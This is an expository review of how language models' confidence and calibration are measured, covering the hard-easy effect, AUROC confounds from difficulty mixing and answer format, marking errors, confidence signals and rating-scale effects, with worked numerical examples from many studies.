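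Some models may have remembered the life tables. Another model, used as a judge, found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3. The average slopes barely changed when Michael and colleagues kept only answers without such signs (0.197 and 0.728), but that left at most 45 answers from each of these three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that reasoning models can do well without remembering the tables, because it had 692 answers without such signs and a slope of 0.18.

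### The explanation by noisy confidence

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise. A question's difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only to the extent that the answerer notices it.

Suppose half of the questions on a test are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The answerer can't reliably tell them apart. Three quarters of the easy questions look easy, and three quarters of the hard ones look hard. Among the questions that look easy, 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80% of the answers are right. Among those that look hard, 60% are right. An answerer who gives ratings of 80 and 60 is therefore perfectly calibrated. But grouping the same answers by actual difficulty gives a different picture:

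| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75% | 90% | −15 |
| Hard | 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60 = 65% | 50% | +15 |

An answerer can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones even if each confidence rating matches its accuracy on the questions given that rating. A hard-easy effect alone therefore doesn't show that a model is biased. Xu and colleagues summarise a related account of human confidence that Don Moore and Paul Healy proposed in 2008. In their account, people's estimates of their own performance regress towards the average, so they are too low on easy tests and too high on hard ones.

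Noise alone would not produce overall overconfidence in this example, because the two differences cancel. The 9-point surplus across the six sets must therefore have another cause. Michael and colleagues think it comes partly from the test containing enough hard questions. They also suggest that models lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing, and that training on human preferences may reward a confident tone.

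Uncertainty about difficulty is also a poor explanation for the LifeEval results, because each question states the margin of error and a model doesn't have to guess whether a 1-year margin is harder than a 20-year one. Claude Haiku 3's nearly constant ratings look more like a failure to convert visible difficulty into a confidence rating. Xu and colleagues suspect something similar in Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, which seemed to default to a standard level of confidence.

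### Why mixed tests can overstate sensitivity

The hard-easy effect concerns calibration, because it compares mean confidence with accuracy. It doesn't measure sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is overconfident by 30 percentage points on a hard set could still give every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, or it could give all its answers the same confidence.

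Differences in difficulty can also raise the AUROC of a model that can't detect its errors within any one level of difficulty. Suppose a model gives 95 to every easy question and 75 to every hard one, with these results for 100 questions of each kind:

| Questions | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| Hard | 75 | 45 | 55 |

All the ratings within each set are tied, so each set's AUROC is 0.50. Pooling the sets gives 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which make 8,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in the 95 × 55 = 5,225 pairs where it comes from the easy set and the wrong answer comes from the hard set. The wrong answer has higher confidence in the 45 × 5 = 225 pairs where the sets are reversed. The other 2,950 pairs are ties, which each count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (5,225 + 1,475) / 8,400 = 0.80.

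The ratings help someone who has a mix of easy and hard questions. Checking 60 of the hard answers would catch about 33 errors, compared with 18 for 60 answers chosen at random. But the ratings wouldn't help someone whose questions are all hard. The AUROC also depends on the mix, and would be 0.75 if the model behaved the same way on 180 easy questions and 20 hard ones.

Real models can show a similar drop. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on English MMLU questions, measuring confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer. The AUROC was 0.82 over all the questions but only 0.54 on the hardest tenth, ranked by the error rates of up to 5,226 other models.

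Lower skill probably explains part of this drop, since AUROC rises with skill even for an ideal observer. Having fewer right answers doesn't explain it by itself. When Grimbly discarded right answers at random until accuracy had fallen by about half, the AUROC hardly changed. The AUROC fell only when the remaining questions were harder.

Grimbly also compared English with translations of the same questions into 16 African languages, where the AUROC was 0.60. The gap in AUROC nearly disappeared when the English results were limited to the hardest questions, chosen so that accuracy matched. But 54–91% of the gap remained when the questions compared had equal population difficulty in English. The models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence or from questions that are harder for the models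 in those languages.

Models' confidence doesn't always distinguish right answers from wrong ones better in easier subjects. Across the six subject areas in Cacioli's study of 33 models, average accuracy had a correlation of −0.31 with average AUROC, which measures how well confidence makes this distinction.

### Detecting errors among equally hard questions

A stricter test is whether confidence still predicts errors when difficulty is held fixed. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on four models that can process images, including Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemini Flash 3. In one task, the model chose which of two patches had the higher contrast. They controlled how strongly each image favoured the right answer, and at each strength they made many images that differed only in irrelevant details, such as random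 noise and small shifts in position.

The study measured confidence as the gap between the model's internal scores for the two answers. Among images of equal strength, answers with a larger gap were more likely to be right in every model and task analysed. For Qwen on the contrast task, image strength alone predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.91 for the gap alone and 0.93 for the two together.

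As the evidence got stronger, the gap widened for correct answers and, in all but one case, narrowed for wrong ones. An ideal observer shows the same pattern. It makes an error on strong evidence only when noise pushes the evidence just past the cut-off, so it has low confidence in that error.

The gap also predicted correctness when the models judged which of two cities had more people, with the population ratio held roughly constant. This control is weaker because a model may know much more about one pair of cities than about another with the same ratio, so its failure rate can differ between the pairs.

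Kumaran and colleagues also told Qwen to withdraw any contrast answer that it thought had less than a 60% chance of being right. Accuracy on the answers it kept was 99.95%, compared with 92.2% before any were withdrawn. But it withdrew 88% of its answers, and 91% of those were right. Qwen's confidence was sensitive to which answers were safest, but it was poorly calibrated, since Qwen was far too cautious for a 60% threshold.

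These results concern the models' internal scores, and there is less evidence on stated confidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, on 45 invented case descriptions with three prompt wordings each. The model had to decide whether a patient's cognitive problems came from an Alzheimer-type disorder or from depression. The evidence varied across cases in how strongly it favoured one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete.

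On the 108 trials that had a right answer, accuracy was 93.5% and the AUROC was 0.876. Across all trials, confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about 5 points when information was missing, but it didn't clearly fall when the evidence conflicted. After Nazzal used a regression to adjust for evidence strength, type of information and prompt wording, confidence was still 5.15 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

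This remaining effect depends on seven errors, all in two of the 12 conditions. Both conditions had moderate evidence for Alzheimer's. Five of the errors came from cases with conflicting signs, and two from cases with missing information. Each condition had only three different case descriptions.

The regression also doesn't fully control for the model's failure rate, because it treats moderate evidence for Alzheimer's and moderate evidence for depression as equally hard. When the signs conflicted, the model got 44% of the moderate Alzheimer's cases right and 100% of the moderate depression cases. Some of the 5 points may therefore reflect which cases this model found hard. Nazzal also reports an M-ratio of 0.31, based on a meta-d' of 1.07. An ideal observer with a d' near 1 would have an AUROC of about 0.66, far below 0.876, so at least one of the estimates is probably unreliable.

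A stronger model, GPT-5.5, made no errors on the same trials, so its AUROC is undefined. Its confidence averaged 79%, so it was underconfident by 21 points.

### When hard problems look easy

How difficult a problem looks can be a poor guide to whether models will get it wrong. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Each problem also had a second version with an irrelevant passage added.

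| Model's difficulty rating | Accuracy on the original version | Accuracy with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 49% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 53% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 49% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 32% |

The models could identify the hardest problems, but among those they rated 6.5 or lower, the difficulty rating had almost no relation to accuracy. Across all problems, the correlation between difficulty rating and accuracy was only −0.19.

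The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 points, yet the models rated the problems 0.18 points easier with the passage than without it. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the ratings showed no sign of the extra difficulty. Accuracy fell most on the problems that looked easiest, partly because the models never solved 42% of the problems they rated hardest, even without the passage, so accuracy on those couldn't fall further.

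Despite the paper's title, Akimitsu measured how hard the models rated the problems before attempting them, not how confident they were in their answers. A model could rate a problem as easy and still become unsure while working on it.

### Which signals follow population difficulty

Bao and colleagues compared several signals from one model with the share of the other models that failed the same problem. Some of the signals came from the model's answers. The researchers reworded each problem in seven ways and counted how often the answers disagreed, and they also sampled seven answers to the original wording. Other signals came from asking the model to rate the problem or its chance of success without solving it. Rank correlations with population difficulty, averaged over four to eight models, were:

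| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Variety of meanings in repeated answers | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Length of the solution | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Stated chance of failure | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Verbal rating from "very sure" to "very unsure" | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Average uncertainty about the next word | 0.24 | 0.26 |

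Small differences between the rows mean little because the rows cover different sets of models. Still, the signals from whole answers matched population difficulty better than the models' own estimates did. The difficulty rating may have matched it better than the stated chance of failure because the models were asked how hard the problem would be for "a strong AI model", which is closer to population difficulty.

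Most of these links remained when Bao and colleagues looked only at problems the model had solved. Disagreement across rewordings still correlated with population difficulty at 0.42 on HARP and 0.55 on E2H-AMC. A user who treats disagreement as a sign of error will therefore also doubt many correct answers to hard problems.

Some of those right answers may have been lucky. Qwen3-8B solved one HARP problem that 75% of the reference models failed. On seven rewordings of the problem, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice, so its own failure rate on that problem was probably high.

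Averaging confidence across models can also reveal a link with difficulty that is of little use for any single model. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, the models' average confidence in a question correlated at 0.50 with its difficulty, but the individual models' AUROCs were low. The correlation fits other evidence that models largely agree on which questions are difficult.

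A model can also fail a problem that most reference models solve, and signals of difficulty then don't help detect the error. For example, Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer to the original wording of a short HARP problem about a square root, even though it answered all seven rewordings correctly and only one in eight reference models failed the problem.

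## Two-choice, multiple-choice and open questions

A question's difficulty depends partly on its answer format. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, gave 17 models from 2024 and 2025 the same factual and scientific questions with and without answer options. The models answered 48% correctly on average with four options and about 23% when answering in their own words.

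Adding answer options to a question changes its difficulty, but it also makes lucky guesses possible and lets a model recognise an answer that it could not have recalled. The options can also include a wrong answer that is more tempting than any the model would have produced itself. Marking changes too, because a letter is easier to check than a sentence. Any of these effects can raise or lower a model's AUROC even if its self-monitoring stays the same.

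### The effect of lucky guesses

Suppose an answerer knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random among *n* options. It always knows which answers are guesses and gives them lower confidence than the answers it knows. No answerer could monitor itself better than this. Its answers fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of all answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known, right | *k* | High |
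| Guessed, right | (1 − *k*)/*n* | Low |
| Guessed, wrong | (1 − *k*)(*n* − 1)/*n* | Low |

In the AUROC's comparisons, a known answer beats every wrong one and scores 1, because all the wrong answers are guesses. A lucky guess has the same confidence as a wrong guess, so it scores ½. The average score of the right answers is therefore

AUROC = [*k* + (1 − *k*)/(2*n*)] / [*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*]

The AUROC equals 1 minus half the share of right answers that are lucky guesses. If the answerer knows half the answers and each question has two options, it gets another 25% of the questions right by luck. A third of its right answers are then lucky, so the AUROC is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. With four options, a fifth of its right answers are lucky, and the AUROC is 0.90. On open questions, a blind guess is almost never right, so the AUROC is 1.00.

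| Share of answers known | Two options | Four options | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The same perfect self-knowledge produces scores from 0.67 to 1.00, and on questions with options the score rises with knowledge alone.

Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, gave students four-option mathematics tests in six experiments. Students who got more answers right also had confidence that better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Simulations showed that lucky guesses alone could produce this link. In a final experiment with both multiple-choice and open questions, the link appeared only with multiple-choice questions.

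The normalised information score doesn't remove the effect of guessing either. For the answerer who knows half the answers and guesses the rest, it is 0.38 with two options, 0.57 with four and 1.00 on open questions. The score rises because a guess between two options leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether it is right, while a guess on an open question is almost certainly wrong and so leaves almost none.

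The lower scores accurately reflect how useful confidence is for filtering answers, because discarding every guess on a two-choice test removes about as many right answers as wrong ones. The scores are misleading only when read as a measure of how well the answerer distinguishes its guesses from its other answers.

### Recognition and partial knowledge

The formula treats the share of questions answered without guessing as the same in every format, but Ackerman's averages suggest that this share varies somewhat for language models. A model that answers 23% of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest among four options would get 0.23 + 0.77/4 = 42% right. The models got 48%, which corresponds to answering 31% without guessing. By this rough estimate, lucky guesses explain most of the gain from adding options, and recognizing the answer or ruling out some options explains the rest.

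A model that can rule out two of four options has about a 50% chance of being right, which puts it between blind guessing and certainty. If its confidence reflects this, it will rate some of its lucky answers higher than its blind guesses, and its AUROC can differ from the formula's value.

Options can also give away the answer. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested four open models that answer questions about sound recordings. When they gave the models the recording and the options without the question, accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 54.2%. They suggest that a model choosing between "a dog barking" and "a car horn" can often pick the sound it hears without knowing the question. Its confidence then partly reflects how well an option fits the recording, a cue that an open question doesn't provide.

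### Wrong options that attract confident errors

The formula also applies only when every error is a low-confidence guess. If an answerer instead knows 50% of the answers, is confidently wrong about 10% and guesses the remaining 40%, its confident errors have the same confidence as its known answers and higher confidence than its lucky guesses. The AUROC therefore falls from 0.83 to 0.69 with two options, from 0.90 to 0.79 with four, and from 1.00 to 0.90 on open questions.

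In this example the open format still has the highest score, because the share of confident errors is the same in every format. In practice that share probably depends on the format. A tempting wrong option can cause a confident error on a question the model would have answered correctly without options. But options can also prevent a confident error, for instance by leaving out the wrong answer the model would otherwise have given. If an answerer who knows half the answers is confidently wrong on 20% of open questions but never on the four-option versions, its AUROC is 0.80 on the open questions and 0.90 with options, which reverses the formula's ranking of the formats.

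Giving a model answer options can help it correct a wrong answer or lead it away from a right one. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, gave five commercial models the same questions with and without options. Excluding open answers that were only partly right, models answered correctly only with options in 19% of cases and only without them in 6%. On one question about summarising a recording, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four of them picked a more dramatic, wrong answer when given options.

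*ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six difficult medical cases, each as both an open and a multiple-choice question. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, the model passed in only one format, ten times on the open question and six times on the multiple-choice one. On a case of degenerative disease in the neck, all seven models passed the open question but only one passed the multiple-choice version. Some verdicts might also have changed between two runs in the same format, so the format may not explain all 16 differences.

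Models can score lower on two-choice questions than on multiple-choice ones, even though a guess is more likely to be right with only two choices. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found average accuracies of about 87.5% on true-or-false questions and 94.5% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer. It used only 32 questions of each kind, and the two sets contained different questions, so the true-or-false ones may have been harder.

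None of these three comparisons measured confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, provide more direct evidence that models assign high confidence to plausible wrong answers. They tested five small open models, the newest being Qwen3.5-9B from 2026. They supplied an answer to each question and had the model write only the probability that the answer was correct. This resembles a true-or-false question, which also presents a single candidate answer.

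On a scale from 0 to 1, the models gave the right answer an average of only 0.06 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The right answer got more confidence in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Scored like an AUROC, with ties counting half, that is 0.55. The models did much better with answers taken from unrelated questions, which got an average confidence of only 0.18. So their stated confidence helped rule out absurd answers but was little help in telling right answers from plausible wrong ones, which test writers usually try to include as options.

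The effect of options on calibration may also depend on the model. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) found that larger models such as GPT-4o were better calibrated overall but more easily distracted, while smaller models benefited more from having options.

### Ackerman's delegation game

Ackerman tested self-monitoring through a decision instead of a confidence rating, in a game with these steps:

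1. The model answers all the questions in an ordinary test, which gives a baseline.
2. A new prompt shows it 50 other questions with its own answers, and reports which of them a simulated teammate got right.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. Its goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right.

A model that can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate mostly those. Nobody asks the model for a confidence score, so it has no reason to produce a high one.

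The game originally used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and SimpleQA, a set of open factual questions. These differ in both subject and format, so Ackerman created the two missing combinations by removing the options from the science questions and having Claude Opus 4 write plausible wrong options for the factual ones.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman's interim report on 11 models, tested whether a model was more accurate in the game than on the full set of questions. Eight models beat chance on the science questions, which were multiple-choice, but only two did on the factual questions, which were open. When the factual questions were given options, several of the models that had failed on them succeeded. The models did substantially worse on the science questions when the options were removed. The format seemed to matter more than the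 subject.

One explanation is that models can judge whether they recognise an answer but not whether they could recall it. The interim report favours two other explanations. The first is that the format changes how readily a model delegates. On the open factual questions, GPT-4o answered too often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too often. A model that delegates at the wrong rate may gain little accuracy even if it is good at predicting which questions it will probably get wrong.

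Second, models often change their answers between the baseline and the game. An unsure model that guesses again among four options has at least a one-in-four chance of being right, but a new guess on an open factual question is almost always wrong. DeepSeek's chat model lost accuracy mainly through such changes, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost accuracy through both unlucky changes and too much delegation.

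To reduce these problems, Ackerman correlated each model's decision to answer or delegate with whether it had been right in the baseline test. By this measure, most of the 11 models showed some self-knowledge on all four question sets, and the differences between the sets shrank. The full paper extended this analysis to 17 models and controlled for visible clues to difficulty, such as the topic and length of a question. The highest correlation was 0.3. Neither the format (p = 0.08) nor the subject (p = 0.32) made a statistically significant difference.

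The final result therefore doesn't support the idea that models need options to judge their own knowledge. It doesn't show that the format is irrelevant either, because the p-value of 0.08 is close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and because lucky guesses lower the correlation on multiple-choice questions. If a model knew 23% of the answers and delegated exactly the questions it didn't know, its decisions would correlate perfectly with its baseline results on open questions. On four-option questions, the correlation would be only 0.64, because the model would have guessed about a quarter of the delegated questions correctly in the baseline. Equal correlations in the two formats could therefore mean that models use their self-knowledge better when they have options.

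The models' self-knowledge was of little practical use in either format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team got more questions right than either member would alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions with answer options and 8.6 on the open factual questions.

### Cacioli's study of open questions

Open questions avoid the problem of lucky guesses, so an AUROC below 1 is better evidence of a flaw in the confidence signal itself. Cacioli measured AUROC for four small open models from 2024 on 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 search queries from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven settings of randomness, for a total of 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer.

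The corrected results, from the version of July 2026, were as follows at a standard setting of randomness:

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information score, TriviaQA | Information score, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
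| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

On TriviaQA, knowing a model's confidence removed 15% to 30% of the uncertainty about whether its answer was right. It removed much less on Natural Questions, where the models also ranked differently. All four models had their lowest information score on science and technology questions. Gemma's scores ranged from 0.08 on those to 0.28 on popular culture.

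These differences affect how much a user gains by filtering out low-confidence answers. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of the TriviaQA answers, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Base and 17 for Gemma. Gemma was still more accurate after filtering, at 80% against 74%, because it started higher. The information score predicted how much accuracy improved but did not predict final accuracy.

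Cacioli also varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often when it is raised. All four models became less accurate as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0. For three of them, the information score changed by at most 0.03, so their confidence remained about equally informative. The score of the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Base, varied by 0.10, about two thirds of the gap between the best and worst models in the table, and its confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell. A comparison between models can therefore depend on the temperature.

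### How a marking error produced a false finding

Earlier versions of Cacioli's study reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. On TriviaQA, the ranking of the four models by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by information score, with Mistral the least accurate and Gemma the most. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of being exact opposites, but the main cause here was the program that marked the answers.

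The program accepted an answer if it matched a listed correct answer exactly or was spelled very similarly. It often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence, such as "The largest lake in Japan is Lake Biwa" when the list contained only "Lake Biwa". Some models write full sentences more often than others. When people checked 1,200 of the answers, they found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

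Cacioli added a rule that accepts any answer containing a listed answer. Agreement with the human markers rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and the rule wrongly accepted few answers (1.4%). Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its information score fell from 0.33 to 0.21, which moved it from first place to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and information score weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions, and Cacioli withdrew the finding.

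Marking errors can raise or lower the AUROC. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. If the marker rejects 20 of the right answers at random, the 60 answers now counted as wrong include 20 that confidence can't distinguish from those still marked right, and the AUROC falls to (40 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.50)/60 = 0.70. But if the marker mostly rejects right answers with low confidence, the remaining ones are easier to separate from the rest by confidence, and the AUROC rises. This seems to have happened with Mistral, whose AUROC was 0.86 with the faulty marks and 0.79 with the corrected ones.

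The correction still misses some right answers. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, people judged 18.4% of the new program's rejections to be wrong, and this share differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Small differences between the models in Cacioli's table may therefore still come from marking errors.

Other studies use a language model as the marker. Ackerman used three, none from the company whose model was being tested, and dropped answers they disagreed on. Model markers handle long sentences better, but *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites evidence that they can be biased and inconsistent. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, warns that even on multiple-choice tests, a strict marker can reject correct answers from smaller models because those models often don't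 follow the requested layout.

An open question can also have several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested the 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B, measuring confidence by how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers. As the number of acceptable answers rose from one to six, accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, but the confidence score fell from 71.6 to 65.6. This is likely because a model that has learned several right answers divides its probability among them, which lowers the score.

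### The same questions with and without options

Few studies have put the same questions to models in several formats and reported sensitivity for each. Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues did so with people and GPT-4. Kim and Kang tested their text models on four question sets, giving two of them both with and without answer options. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 on the open questions across all four sets. For the multiple-choice versions, they report only how much the gap between two confidence signals changed with the prompt.

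Grace and Wang provide the fullest recent figures, though for audio models. They removed the options from four collections of questions and measured confidence from the models' word probabilities. With options, the signal was the probability of the first token of the answer, which was normally the option letter. Without them, one comparable signal was the probability of the least certain token in the answer. The averages for the four models were:

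| Question set | Accuracy with options | Accuracy without | AUROC with options | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 70% | 29% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| MMSU | 57% | 30% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MMAR | 54% | 28% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AQUA-Bench | 50% | 59% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Average | 58% | 37% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The guessing formula predicts a higher AUROC without answer options, but the average was lower. AUROC rose only on AQUA-Bench, where the models also became more accurate. Some AQUA-Bench questions have no valid answer, and Grace and Wang think models can say so more easily in their own words. On the other sets, something else, such as confident errors or a noisier signal, offset any gain from fewer lucky guesses.

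The choice of signal accounts for part of the gap. Grace and Wang also sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much the answers differed. With that signal, the average AUROC was 0.71 with options and 0.70 without, so the format made almost no difference overall.

The two versions of the test also differed in other ways. Grace and Wang dropped questions that made no sense without options, including almost a quarter of MMSU. They used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to mark the open answers, and its mistakes could have lowered the AUROC on those questions. The figures show that removing the options doesn't always raise a model's measured sensitivity, but they don't separate the effect of the format from the effects of the marker and the confidence signal.

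## Ways of asking for or reading off confidence

In Grace and Wang's audio tests, removing the answer options lowered the average AUROC when confidence came from word probabilities but barely changed it when confidence came from repeated answers, even though the models and questions were the same. Part of an apparent effect of answer format on a model's sensitivity can therefore come from the confidence signal used.

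### Five common signals

Suppose a model answers "Lake Biwa" when asked for Japan's largest lake. Researchers can get a confidence value for that answer in at least five ways.

**Stated confidence.** The model gives its confidence as a number when asked, and a program extracts the number from the reply. Some studies instead ask for a phrase such as "fairly confident" and convert it to a number.

**Token probability.** Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. On a four-choice question, researchers read the log-probability ℓ of each option letter and rescale the four values so that they add up to 1:

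*p*(A) = e^ℓ(A) / [e^ℓ(A) + e^ℓ(B) + e^ℓ(C) + e^ℓ(D)]

For a multiple-choice question, the letter with the highest probability is the answer, and its probability is the confidence. For an open answer, a common choice is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If "Lake Biwa" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.99, the confidence is (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99)^(1/3) = 0.89. This value depends partly on wording, because a model that knows the fact may still divide its probability between "Lake Biwa" and "Biwa".

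In **P(True)**, the model receives the question and its own answer, then labels the answer A (true) or B (false). Its confidence is the probability it assigns to A.

**Agreement.** The model answers the question several times with some randomness, and confidence is the share of replies that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten replies mean "Lake Biwa", confidence is 0.7. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the precision of this measure depends on the number of samples. With three samples, the only possible values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

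**Keep or withdraw.** After answering, the model decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, adapted this method from a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith, in which people chose which of their answers to volunteer. The signal has only two values, so its AUROC is ½ × (1 + share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn).

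The signals also differ in the model access and computation they require, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares. Stated confidence and agreement need only the model's text, so they work with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. Measuring agreement multiplies the computation by the number of samples. Token probability adds almost no computation but requires access to the probabilities.

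### The rating scale

Even a small change to the request can affect the confidence a model states. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models the same questions but varied the scale for rating confidence. The questions came from MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since overtaken by newer versions.

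Each model's three most common ratings on the 0–100 scale made up 78–92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, but only 79% of those were right.

| Model | Share of top three ratings | M-ratio, 0–5 scale | M-ratio, 0–20 scale | M-ratio, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
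| Llama 4 Scout | 82% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 90% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Every model had its highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale, 0.03 to 0.07 higher than on the usual 0–100 scale. Accuracy stayed about the same.

Models seem to choose confidence ratings partly by how familiar the numbers are. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, 71–83% of ratings were still multiples of five. When it ran from 60 to 100, the models kept choosing ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings were clearly outside the range.

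These M-ratios can't be compared with those from two-choice tasks. The questions had several options or none, so Dai and Wang calculated d' by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of question, a workaround that Cacioli rejects. This matters for Llama 4 Scout, whose meta-d' was only slightly higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale (1.55 against 1.52), while its M-ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.83. Most of that gain seems to come from a lower d', although the model was about equally accurate on both scales.

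The coarse scales may also have been at a disadvantage. Dai and Wang counted a rating as high if it was above a fixed point, such as 90% of the scale. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top rating is above 90%. Their results are good evidence that the scale affects measured sensitivity, but weaker evidence that 0–20 is the best choice.

### What clustering does to the AUROC

Clustered ratings create ties, which pull the AUROC towards 0.5. The ideal observer with a d' of 2, who gets 84% of two-choice questions right, shows how large this effect can be:

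| Ratings available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A finely graded scale | 0.80 |
| Two ratings, divided at the best point (60% of answers high) | 0.73 |
| Two ratings, with 95% of answers high | 0.56 |

The observer has the same evidence in all three cases and loses information only when reporting it. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), a corrected analysis of the keep-or-withdraw test, provides a real example. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew three of its 30 wrong answers and none of its 422 right ones. Every withdrawal was justified, but the AUROC is only 0.55.

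Clustering also affects which cut-offs are useful. In Cacioli's study of 33 models on MMLU, the median model gave 91% of its answers a confidence of 90 or more. With a cut-off of 50, Cacioli classed 24 of the models as unusable for filtering, mainly because nearly all their errors had confidence above 50. With a cut-off of 90 or 95, 28 or 29 of the models separated errors from right answers better than chance.

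Some other measures handle tied confidence ratings badly. One is the area under the curve of a model's accuracy as its least confident answers are discarded. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that common software discards tied answers one at a time, as if the ratings had ranked them. This makes the score too high when many answers have the same rating.

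### The wording of the request

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 about their confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. Each model received 3,000 factual and mathematical questions. Before the study, the researchers decided that the three signals should have rank correlations of at least 0.60 if they measured the same thing. The actual values were:

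| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass choice | −0.07 |
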